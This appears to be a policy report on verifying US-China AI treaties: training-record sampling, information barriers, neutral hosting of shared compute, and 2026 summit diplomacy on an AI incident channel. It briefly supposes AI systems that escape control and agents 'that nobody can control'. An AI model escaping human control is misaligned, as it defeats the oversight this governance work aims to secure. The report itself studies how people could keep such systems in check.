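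The network gives a better clue, because chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that run a finished one. Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference to prevent large training runs. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal links and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry text to and from users but not the updates that chips share during training. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to any code. This suits a third state well, since its staff could check the cables and seal the cabinets without learning anything about the models.

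Another approach is to record all data that enters or leaves the site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that does this using hashes, short codes that a computer calculates from a file. Any change to the file produces a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. The device calculates hashes of all the traffic and sends them to the verifier, while the data centre keeps the traffic. The verifier can later pick any hash and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure checking facility. If the operator can't produce it, the verifier knows something is wrong.

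Each side can also watch the device. Optical splitters, which divide a beam of light without any electronics, let the operator see everything that goes to the verifier and confirm that it consists only of hashes. The two sides don't have to trust the same processor. This weakens the case for a third state in this part of the system, because the two powers could run the device themselves. But the design doesn't cover the checking facility, where someone has to examine the actual data. Nor does it prevent secret computation inside the site, though it aims to stop the operator from getting the results out.

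### Signed records and random checks

A developer can create evidence of a training run as it happens. At regular intervals, it saves a copy of the partly trained model, called a checkpoint, and logs the code and data used since the last one. It then calculates a hash of the record, adds a digital signature and deposits both with a registrar. The signature ties the record to the developer, and the deposit date prevents the developer from rewriting it later. A third state could act as the registrar, much like a notary who dates and stores a sealed envelope. It wouldn't need to read the record, and neither power could accuse the other of altering the archive.

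A signed record may have been false when it was signed, so someone has to check it. The checker loads one checkpoint, repeats the next stretch of training with the logged code and data, and compares the result with the following checkpoint. If the two match closely enough, the record for that stretch is probably true. Repeating a whole run would take as much computing as the original, so Scher and Thiergart propose repeating only parts of it, in a data centre that every party trusts not to leak. They call such a centre "a tall order". The two powers can't easily provide one for each other, because each would have to send its models to a building the other controls.

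Random sampling keeps the work manageable. Suppose that each record covers an equal amount of computing and that 2 per cent of a site's records are false. A single random check then has a 98 per cent chance of landing on a true record. The chance that two checks both land on true records is 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96 per cent. For 114 checks it is 0.98^114, or about 10 per cent, so the chance of finding at least one false record is:

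1 − 0.98^114 ≈ 0.90

The result hardly depends on the number of records, provided there are many more than 114, so inspectors could check a site with 10,000 records or a million with the same effort. Smaller frauds take more checks to find.

| Share of records that are false | Checks for a 90% chance of finding one | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 2% | 114 | 228 |
| 1% | 230 | 459 |
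| 0.1% | 2,302 | 4,603 |

Falsification of 2 per cent of a site's records is a realistic concern. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and 2 per cent of that is 144,000. At that rate, an operator could hide enough computing for a banned run in about two months. At a site ten times larger, falsifying 0.2 per cent would be enough, and inspectors would need about ten times as many checks.

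Above all, the example assumes that the false records are in the pool from which the inspector draws. If the operator doesn't list a secret cluster, no number of checks on the listed records will find it. If half of the false records are missing from the pool, the 114 checks' chance of success falls from 90 to 68 per cent. Sampling therefore works only alongside a chip register, meters and a search for hidden sites. The meters show how much computing the records should add up to, and a large gap is itself evidence.

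The example also assumes that the operator can't predict or influence which records the inspector will choose. A third state could make the draw, or the two powers could each commit to a secret number, then reveal both and combine them to select the records. The example further assumes that re-running a false record always exposes it. If it did so only half the time, the chance would again fall to 68 per cent. Baker and colleagues list this problem as unsolved, because researchers still need tests that catch code and data designed to pass a partial re-run.

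For comparison, in the prisoner's dilemma earlier in the report, cheating was no longer worthwhile once the chance of early detection passed one-third. Under the example's assumptions, 21 checks would reach that level, if the inspectors finished them before the cheater gained an advantage.

### How an information barrier works

An inspector who re-runs a record has to handle secrets, but needs to know only whether the record is true. Nuclear inspectors faced this problem first. When a state has agreed to dismantle a warhead, an inspector may want to confirm that a sealed container holds one. A full reading of the container's radiation could confirm this, but it would also reveal details of the weapon's design. An information barrier puts the detector and a simple computer inside a closed box. The computer compares the reading with values that both sides agreed on beforehand, then turns on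 a green or red light, and the inspector sees only the light.

Both sides then have to trust the box. The owner of the warhead fears that the box will store or transmit the reading, and the inspector fears that it will show green whatever is in the container. Usually, the two sides start by designing the box together from parts simple enough for both to examine. The owner provides several identical boxes, and the inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes others home to dismantle. The owner doesn't know which box the inspector will pick, so tampering with any of them is risky. The box used for the measurement never leaves the owner's site, and the two sides test it beforehand on an object that should turn on the red light. Britain and Norway built and tried devices of this kind in joint exercises.

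For an AI training record, the box would be a group of checking computers with no connection to the outside world:

1. The developer sends the starting checkpoint, code and data in encrypted form, and the computers unlock them only inside the barrier.
2. The computers calculate the hashes of these files and compare them with the hashes that the developer deposited during training. This shows that the developer has not substituted other files.
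3. They repeat the chosen stretch of training and compare the result with the next checkpoint.
4. They report "match" or "no match" and erase everything else.

A third state's main contribution as a verifier would be custody of the computers between inspections. It could own the building that houses them, guard the doors and hold one of three keys, with Washington and Beijing holding the others, so that none of the three could open the machines alone. If American guards watched the computers, Beijing would worry that they might tamper with them, and Washington would have the same worry about Chinese guards.

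A barrier limits what each answer reveals, but many answers together can reveal a lot. Suppose an inspector could ask repeatedly whether a run used more than a certain number of operations, choosing a new number after each answer. Each answer could halve the range of possibilities, so 20 answers could narrow it by a factor of about a million. The two sides therefore have to agree on the questions and the number of checks in advance. They also need a procedure for failed checks, because honest records sometimes fail. Small rounding differences between computers can change the result of a re-run, and Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that precise replay remains difficult.

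### Testing models together

The same kind of barrier could let a third state test a finished model while protecting both sides' secrets. The developer wants to protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The tester may want to keep its questions secret, because a test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon itself contains sensitive information, and because a developer who knew the questions could train the model to pass.

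Scher and Thiergart suggest running such tests in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and hides the data from both. A hash of the weights would show whether the tested model was the one the company later released. Special chips could give stronger guarantees but may be scarce at first. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes using a limited supply only to test final models, instead of monitoring whole training runs. Installing a few hundred such chips in one testing centre would be a much smaller project than refitting every data centre in two countries. According to the paper, however, the chips would reveal nothing about data centres that lack them.

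Verification is probably the easiest job to give to a third state. Singapore's government already works on testing AI systems, and a testing centre can be useful before any treaty exists. Under the draft treaty, officials of a new technical body would run the tests, and governments would receive at most a summary unless the body's head judged that more disclosure might help prevent human extinction. But Scher and Thiergart point out that the science of evaluation is at an early stage, so even with secure tests, a neutral laboratory could certify that a model passed without anyone being sure that it was safe.

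### Would the two powers trust anyone else's inspectors?

The draft treaty is also the best evidence against relying on outsiders. Its executive council starts with two members, the United States and China, which decide by consensus and can each veto the technical body's decisions. A training run in the monitored range needs written approval from on-site inspectors representing both countries. The two governments would also interview AI researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Each would run its own verification effort with its own intelligence agencies, and the technical body would have to give both of them everything it learned, so a neutral registrar couldn't hold anything back. Scher and colleagues expect both governments to require verification "founded on their own analysis", and it's hard to imagine either one relying on a Swiss report for its security.

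But the draft, written by researchers and not by either government, also leaves gaps that outsiders could fill. In a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site, the inspected state must allow access within 24 hours, and both it and the state that requested the inspection must approve the team. Washington would probably reject Chinese inspectors for a sensitive American site, and Beijing would probably reject Americans. Both are more likely to accept Swiss or Singaporean inspectors, as they accepted neutral inspectors in Korea.

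A more serious gap is that the council has to approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so while the council has only two members, either can block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a much larger council vote to stop it. An AI agreement could give a third state, or a small panel of them, the power to order a limited number of visits each year. The two powers might refuse, but then each would have to accept that the other could block any inspection it feared.

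Third-state inspectors would therefore add to the powers' own checks instead of replacing them. They would be most useful when the two powers disagreed. If Washington accused Beijing of cheating but kept its evidence secret, other governments would have little reason to believe the accusation. A sealed record held by a neutral state would give them something to examine.

### Specialists and spies

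Small states also have few people with experience developing frontier AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, most of them in the United States and China. Much inspection work doesn't require this experience. Technicians can count chips, read meters and inspect seals. They can also confirm that a machine is off, which matters because the draft treaty requires operators to switch off any AI hardware that inspectors can't otherwise verify.

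Recognising a disguised training run is much harder. An inspector has to know how much work a cluster should be able to do and what a genuine training log looks like, and few people outside the leading companies know this. A third state could hire engineers from those companies, but many would be American or Chinese, which would again raise doubts about loyalty. More realistically, it would follow procedures that American and Chinese experts had designed together, so it could be trusted as a custodian but would be less able to investigate.

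A centre that checked both countries' records would also give their intelligence services a strong reason to break in, because it would at times hold some of the most valuable software in the world. Sampling doesn't solve this, because checking even a short stretch of training requires a full copy of the partly trained model. One answer is to put a centre guarded by third-state staff inside each country, so that models never cross a border. The host government would then control the roads, the power supply and nearby buildings, which makes tampering easier. A site in Switzerland or Singapore would be outside either power's territory, but both powers would have to send their models abroad.

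A small state also cannot guarantee that its own computers are trustworthy, because it has to buy the chips. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey which found that no single technique gives enough assurance that a capable adversary has not hidden a flaw in a chip during design or manufacture. China would have reason to distrust a checking centre full of American chips. The centre could repeat each sample on American and Chinese machines and investigate any disagreement, but different chips round numbers differently, which would produce more false alarms.

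### What is ready

In a working paper that had not been peer reviewed, Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification. The three technical layers are security features built into chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. They warn that states could probably get around the technical layers until research advances substantially.

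| Method | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Whistleblower channels and interviews | Usable now, but they depend on insiders' loyalty and honesty (Baker and colleagues) |
| On-site chip counts and cameras | Usable now if states allow access (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Tracking new chips from the factory | Feasible while so few companies make them (Koopmanschap and Barten) |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Likely to need only minor changes to existing technology (Scher and Thiergart) |
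| Hashes of all network traffic | Design published in 2026; a demonstration device would take a small team a few months (Cankaya and colleagues) |
| Re-running records at a trusted site | Needs a secure site and better tests for faked records (Baker and colleagues) |
| Secure monitoring inside chips | Perhaps two to five years of development, then time to install (Scher and colleagues) |

Supporters reply that inspectors can often make up for missing technology with more access. Scher and Thiergart make this argument, which helps the case for third states because more access puts more people in sensitive buildings and makes their nationality matter more. More access also makes an agreement more burdensome for the states involved. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) judged that states would probably accept a smaller verification burden for AI than for nuclear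 weapons because AI security was a relatively low priority, although it expected the difference to shrink as the risks became more pressing.

Verification institutions may take longer to build than the devices. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats an earlier estimate that bodies like those of the nuclear regime could take "years or decades" to build. Meanwhile, verification gets harder as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for two years, a model that now takes 10^24 operations to train would need about a ninth as many, and 16 H100s could train it in 81 days instead of two years. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research into more efficient methods. This restriction is harder to verify because a few people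 with ordinary computers can do some of the research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* catalogues 28 ways to check such limits, including automated code reviews and sting operations.

A third state could start on some of this without waiting for a treaty. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for teams that try to defeat the proposed methods. Switzerland could deposit signed records of the next training run for Apertus, its open language model, and invite American and Chinese engineers to choose samples of the run, repeat them and look for ways to cheat. The trial would show how often honest records fail the checks and what resources each check requires. It would be a weaker test of the information barrier, because an open model has few secrets to protect.

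## The case for hosting shared AI facilities on neutral soil

A government can abandon a promise more easily than it can recover computers it has placed in another country, and supporters of neutral hosting want to use this difference. Their proposals range from a locked store for model files to a laboratory that would build the world's most capable AI.

Many of these proposals are called "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva. Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, suggested the idea at a Geneva conference in 2017, according to GCSP, the training centre that Greminger runs. People have since used the name for very different things. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites a Simon Institute count of 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects. Some would test other developers' models, some would train their own, and some would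 mainly give Europe more computing power.

### A joint laboratory

A more modest laboratory would do only safety research. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes an "AI Safety Project" that would have its own compute and engineers, and access to leading models by agreement with their developers. Member states could own it, perhaps with companies and civil society groups. Any large funder could close it by leaving, and developers could severely limit its work by withdrawing their models. It would make safety work cheaper and faster for both sides, but this would reduce the wish to race only indirectly, and a government that expected to gain from being the sole leader would still have that reason to race.

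American and Chinese scientists could probably work together at a shared facility on neutral soil, because they already collaborate. China has been the largest foreign collaborator of American AI safety researchers since 2017, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), although most American work has no foreign co-author. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warns that joint research could spread knowledge with military uses, and that companies might do less safety research of their own. It recommends restricting membership, protecting information and giving companies' researchers joint appointments.

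*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) goes much further. It proposes merging a leading lab from each country, perhaps OpenAI and DeepSeek, and having both governments direct their AI investment to the merged lab. The lab would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version.

Goldstein and Salib's argument rests on how easily software can be copied. Unlike a missile, a model can be given to a rival without the giver losing it. If the leader always shared, neither government could be alone in front, and the payoff of 5 that drives the prisoner's dilemma would disappear. A simple promise to share isn't credible, because either government could hand over an inferior model and keep a better one secret. Goldstein and Salib therefore want the joint lab to be the best in the world, so that each government knows it has the leading model.

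The two governments would back the lab jointly, and neither could switch off a model once the other had a copy. Running a model also takes chips, however, and Goldstein and Salib propose splitting that computing power roughly equally. This would require a very large concession from the American side. If it has 16 units for every Chinese one, the overall ratio between the two countries' leading labs, an equal split would leave each side with 8.5 units, and the Americans would give up 47 per cent of their computing power.

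Goldstein and Salib name no host country, and the most detailed plan for an international project does not use neutral soil. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which its author calls work in progress, proposes the United States and eight of its allies as founders. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes and half of the data centres, and China could join later. To stop the United States from seizing the project, the leaders of every founding country would have a kill switch for the data centres. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and two-thirds of them would have to agree to unlock it. Location still matters a great deal unless engineers can make these controls work even when soldiers enter the building.

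### A computing centre under joint control

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a data centre on neutral soil that a third state or an international body would run and both rivals would inspect. In normal operation, nothing would enter or leave unless both rivals agreed. Each might also keep the right to wipe or destroy every device that stores data, in case someone attacked the site. Either rival could therefore end the work, and the host could do so by cutting the power.

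A small centre of this kind would only check records. Inspectors who rerun the computing behind 114 of a site's 10,000 records, as in the earlier example, redo about 1.1 per cent of the site's computing. At that rate, checking sites with a million H100s between them would take about 11,400 H100s, which draw 11 to 12 megawatts.

Harack and colleagues also consider a much larger centre, where the two powers would build and run AI models. Inspectors could check a model without moving it to another building, and they would have fewer sites to watch. Each power's chips would also serve as a deposit, which it would lose if it left the agreement. If this loss is c on the scale of the prisoner's dilemma, racing alone is worth 5 − c, which is less than 4 when c is greater than 1. Harack and colleagues suggest that the two powers could increase their deposits gradually and in step, so that neither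 had to take a large risk at the start.

The powers would have to agree on what counts as an equal deposit. If China put in half its compute and the United States matched it chip for chip, the Americans would risk only about 3 per cent of theirs. If each put in half, the United States would have to send 16 times as much as China. Chips also lose value as better ones appear, so both sides would have to keep adding to their deposits to maintain the same deterrent.

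Harack and colleagues think construction could start immediately, but they know of no robust public solution to some of the security problems. They recommend building several centres in different countries, so that no single host could win concessions by threatening to close one.

### Testing sites and sealed model files

A testing site would require less of both powers. The host state or an international body could own it, and developers could stop its work by refusing to send models. Chatham House thinks a CERN for AI might be uniquely placed to broker access to the most advanced systems, so that researchers could compare their safety. Each government would learn more about what the other's companies had built, but would still stand to gain from racing alone.

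A third state could also store encrypted copies of each power's model files, which that power would still own. Harack and colleagues describe a method that requires both rivals' keys to read the data, with the option of further keys for neutral parties. If Washington, Beijing and the host must all use their keys, any one of them can block access, and losing a key could make the files permanently unreadable. If any two keys are enough, the host can side with one rival against the other, which gives it a deciding vote even if it only wanted to store the files.

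Models are easy to copy, which helps Goldstein and Salib's argument but weakens this one. A company can deposit a model and keep using another copy, so custody alone doesn't slow anyone down. Custody could work as a penalty if the host had to give a cheater's model to the rival. But with an American lead of six to nine months, a deposited American model would be of little use to China after that time. The host would also have to judge who had cheated.

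### The law that protects a site

A headquarters agreement is a treaty in which a host state grants immunities to an international body on its soil. Typically, the host's police cannot enter without permission, its courts cannot hear claims against the body, and its officials cannot search the body's archives. CERN signed one with Switzerland in 1955. Chatham House argues that CERN's status protects it from political pressure better than even national laboratories can be protected.

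CERN's rules would need to change for a shared AI facility. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), each member state has one vote on CERN's council, and most decisions need only a simple majority. Under that rule, a facility with two members would deadlock whenever they disagreed, and in one with many members, small states could outvote the powers that had supplied the chips. CERN's immunity from local courts would also be a problem, because people living near an AI laboratory with the same protection could not ask a judge there to stop a dangerous training run. *The Black Hole Case* concerns attempts to stop CERN's Large Hadron Collider in court, for fear that it would create a black hole. Physicists had good reasons to dismiss the fear, but the immunity would have applied even if they had lacked such reasons.

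A data embassy is a narrower arrangement between two states. Estonia keeps servers in Luxembourg under a 2017 treaty, and Luxembourg's authorities may not enter the premises without Estonian consent. The two governments wrote the treaty because the 1961 Vienna Convention, which protects ordinary embassies, does not mention data centres. This model would suit sealed files, which Washington and Beijing could each keep in a locked room, but it would suit a joint laboratory badly because neither would accept the other's authority over shared machines.

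A treaty can't physically protect a shared facility. Harack and colleagues warn that any plan must assume the host could seize the site by force, however unlikely that seems.

### What rivals have put into shared sites

| Site | Start | Members or funders | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN, near Geneva | 1954 | 12 European states at first, 25 by 2025 | Basic research in physics |
| International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna | 1972 | Scientific organisations from 12 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union | Research on shared problems such as energy and pollution |
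| IAEA uranium bank, Kazakhstan | Opened 2017, stocked 2019 | The IAEA owns it; funders included the United States, the EU, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Norway and a private foundation | Reserve fuel for states that cannot buy it elsewhere |
| Estonian data embassy, Luxembourg | Treaty signed 2017 | Estonia and Luxembourg | Backups of essential state records |

None of these sites held anything a rival could not do without. CERN's founders put it in Switzerland to ensure its neutrality, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*, but neither superpower joined. The Soviet Union and its allies opened their own institute at Dubna in 1956. CERN does no military work and publishes its results, so members had few secrets at stake. Scientists from non-member states came to play a significant part in its experiments, according to *Towards the European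 strategy for particle physics*. Russia's cooperation agreement with CERN ended in November 2024 because of the war in Ukraine.

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria is the closest political precedent for a shared AI facility, because Americans and Soviets worked there together during the Cold War. Countries joined through national scientific bodies, which limited governments' direct involvement. When the Reagan administration ended government support in 1982, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences maintained the US membership. Both countries could leave easily because neither needed the institute's research papers and computer models for its security.

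The uranium bank's purpose is closer to that of a shared AI facility. The bank promises a country fuel if ordinary suppliers fail, which gives it less reason to build its own enrichment plant that could also make material for bombs. Russia and China agreed to let shipments cross their territory. But the bank holds at most 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough to fill one large reactor, and the nuclear powers gave up nothing they needed. Iran continued to enrich uranium after the bank opened.

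Estonia put copies of vital records, including its population and land registers, in Luxembourg, but Luxembourg is a fellow member of the EU and NATO. Estonia also kept the originals at home, so it could make new copies if the servers were lost.

Advocates have other precedents. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* presents the satellite organisation as proof that several countries can jointly build a technology of commercial and strategic importance, though it does not claim that AGI should follow the same path. Intelsat began under American leadership in 1964, and the Soviet Union responded with a separate organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. Harack and colleagues point to the European Coal and Steel Community, which dealt directly with its members' security and prosperity. This is a better precedent, since France and West Germany had recently been enemies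 when they agreed in 1951 to put two industries essential for war under a common authority. But by then they were on the same side in the Cold War, and the mines and steelworks stayed on national soil.

### Chips, electricity and Europe's own project

A shared facility on neutral soil could still be subject to American export controls, which continue to apply to American chips after they leave the country and cover many foreign chips made with American technology. A headquarters agreement binds the host country but does not remove those controls. China could reasonably fear that the United States would block replacement parts or forbid Chinese staff to use the machines. Advocates can reply that the United States would issue the licences as part of any deal, and that chips already installed would keep working for a while if it later withdrew them. Including Chinese chips would give China some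 protection, but the equipment would be slower or less compatible.

The company that runs the centre also matters. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 775 data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 48 per cent of them by investment value, and Chinese companies operated 5 per cent. These figures are rough because the data end in 2024 and more than half of the projects had no identifiable operator. The United States and China both have laws that compel their companies to provide data stored abroad, so a neutral centre would need an operator from neither country.

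Singapore has little room for a large site. Its deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, told a Washington conference in April 2026 that the government was "very selective" about new data centres because of limited space and energy, according to CNA's *Singapore's rules on AI*. The government reserves capacity for critical uses and works with Johor in Malaysia and Batam in Indonesia. In 2024 it planned at least 300 megawatts of extra capacity, enough for about 300,000 H100s, which is equal to about 1.5 per cent of the frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide. A 12-megawatt checking centre would fit. A centre for training frontier models would probably have to go to Johor or Batam, and both powers would then have to trust Malaysia or Indonesia as the host.

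Switzerland's difficulty is political, since an EU-led initiative might exclude it. In February 2025 the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a €200 billion AI investment programme and said that Europe wanted to replicate CERN's success. A Commission spokeswoman then told Swissinfo that the initiative was "normally" for EU countries, and the Swiss communications ministry said there were no concrete discussions about taking part or hosting. That risk has since eased somewhat. In October 2025 Switzerland joined the EU's network of AI Factories with a centre focused on meteorology, according to GGBA's *Switzerland joins European AI Factory network with new HEARTS antenna* (2025). Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* also lists Switzerland among the trusted partners that could share control of a European laboratory from the start.

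Switzerland would lose money and expertise if it were excluded from the European project, but exclusion wouldn't prevent it from hosting a site for the United States and China. Joining might make Switzerland look less neutral, because the project is meant to make Europe more competitive. The country has plenty of AI researchers, with more than 110 for every 100,000 people in 2025, according to Swissinfo's *In AI arms race, Swiss neutrality is double-edged sword*. However, many of the leading employers in Zurich are American companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Beijing would notice this when the centre began hiring.

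Switzerland has also launched the International Computation and AI Network, which pools computing power, data and researchers from several countries. The network works on climate, farming, health and humanitarian aid, so neither power has to slow its own AI development to take part. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), mentions a partnership with AI Singapore to adapt the Swiss language model for Southeast Asia.

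### Adding a competitor

A shared laboratory could make the race worse if the national programmes continued alongside it. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that, without a pause, the politically realistic version would be another lab building models, two or three generations behind the leaders. Several European supporters want a lab that competes with the leaders. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) presents the idea as a way to restore the continent's technological sovereignty.

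The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) proposes a wider alliance in which "bridge powers", countries outside the United States and China, would pool their resources. It estimates that they could probably produce frontier models within a few years, though keeping up would take much more investment. By its count, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in such countries, but that figure includes people who now work in American labs and might not want to leave. If the alliance succeeded, the United States and China would each have another rival.

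Forethought proposes requiring members to stop frontier training outside the joint project. Countries that refused would lose AI-related trade with the members, while those that complied would receive access to models and a share of the equity. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that if every frontier developer has to spend heavily on safety and security before starting, a single well-protected project may be cheaper to make safe than several separate ones.

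These replies work only if the United States and China first agree to close, merge or strictly limit their leading programmes. A joint laboratory couldn't reduce the pressure to race without that agreement, and inspectors would still have to look for secret projects. A small checking centre doesn't require either power to close anything. It could begin with a few thousand chips and take on larger deposits later if both governments found that their secrets were safe there.

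## The case that Washington and Beijing will settle it themselves

Even a small verification centre in Geneva would need the American and Chinese governments to agree first on what it should check. Sceptics of outside help doubt that two governments that had got that far would need a mediator. In their view, the two can make a deal directly if they want one, and a Swiss or Singaporean diplomat can't make up for a lack of will on either side.

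### Why a go-between may add little

Only the American and Chinese governments can order their own AI companies to slow down. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, says that before the two countries can warn each other about AI accidents, each needs a domestic system that makes its big AI companies report them. Singapore can host a seminar on incident reports, but it can't make OpenAI or DeepSeek file them with their own governments.

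Secrecy is another reason to keep the group small. A Chinese official who explains to an American how a Chinese system escaped control is admitting a weakness to a rival. A third government would give the American no further information, and it could leak what the official said. Triolo thinks whether any incident channel survives will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

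Direct talks also let the two governments trade concessions across subjects. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, handle both tariffs and AI. Either side could offer a tariff cut in return for concessions on AI, and China could also offer rare-earth minerals that American industry needs. A mediator who deals only with AI has nothing comparable to offer.

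### From the Beijing summit to the incident channel

The best support for this view is that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, each time in the United States or China.

The United States and China agreed in Beijing in May to open a new AI dialogue. They also planned boards to discuss trade and investment, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the later agreements.

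Bessent and He returned to AI on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. Bessent told reporters afterwards that he had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI accidents, and that both sides had agreed to keep talking (차, 2026, *미중, 정상회담 앞 무역·AI 의제 조율…베선트 "매우 성공적"*). Roytburg (2026) wrote in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue. However, their officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in 2024.

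Trump hosted Xi in Washington later that week. He wrote beforehand that he wanted to leave "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI, "exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same. At the White House on 24 September, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

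The summit still produced an AI incident channel, a direct line between the two governments for serious incidents, and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The White House announced both in a fact sheet late on 25 September, which Berkowitz (2026) summarised in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese foreign ministry described them in similar terms, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

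The two accounts use different names for the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", or SI. The Chinese ministry kept writing "AI", though it said that it respected Trump's change of term and "attaches importance" to it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). The difference does little harm in the name of a dialogue, but it would matter in a treaty because both sides would have to know which systems the text covered.

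Both governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued the new working groups because they could stop disputes from escalating. On 28 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the dialogue an "important pathway" for AI governance but repeated that the United Nations should have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Beijing evidently doesn't see talks between the two powers as replacing wider ones.

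Bessent described his plans for the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). He had earlier mentioned AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups as other possible subjects. Neither government gains from these dangers, so they fit the assurance game, in which both sides prefer joint restraint. Nothing on Bessent's list would limit how fast either country builds AI.

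### Different accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for the third time on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum, three days after Washington announced a new chip rule. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship, according to the official Chinese account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xinhua reported that Xi said the two countries should ensure human control of AI, but it did not present this as part of the agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry also reported that Trump called for cooperation on super intelligence, but it described no specific safety mechanism, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) pointed out.

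Bessent claimed more the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He said the technology "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Reuters, carried by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If he is right, the agreement goes well beyond Xi and Joe Biden's 2024 statement in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons.

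But no written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The governments would also have to decide which actions are "major" and how much a human has to do. An officer with ten seconds to approve a machine's list of targets is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

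Trump told the APEC meeting that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Back at the White House on 20 November, he announced that he and Xi would set up "some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

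| Who spoke | What it covered | How he presented it |
|---|---|---|
| Xi, as reported by Xinhua | Human control of all AI | Something the two countries should ensure |
| Bessent, on CNBC | Human involvement in military decisions | Already agreed by both presidents |
| Trump, at the White House | "Joint guardrails", with no details | Agreed in principle, with the content still to come |

Trump's two statements are compatible if he objects to rules made by a large group of states but not to a pact with Xi. That reading supports the sceptics of mediation, because it suggests he would resist any arrangement that gave other countries a say. He also described the United States and China as the only leading players, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). But in the same remarks he said "Whoever wins SI wins", which is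 how a government in a prisoner's dilemma thinks. Cui Fan, a Beijing economist quoted by the newspaper, thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

The presidents plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, according to Вести.ru's *Трамп*, a Russian report of 5 December. Trade may leave little time for AI there, since AsiaOne expects the meeting to deal with unfinished tariff cuts and the future of their countries' trade truce.

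### What the incident channel leaves open

The governments have not said what counts as an incident, who will answer or what each side will disclose. InfoCom adds that the White House gave no start date for the channel, and Xinhua's account of Shenzhen doesn't mention it.

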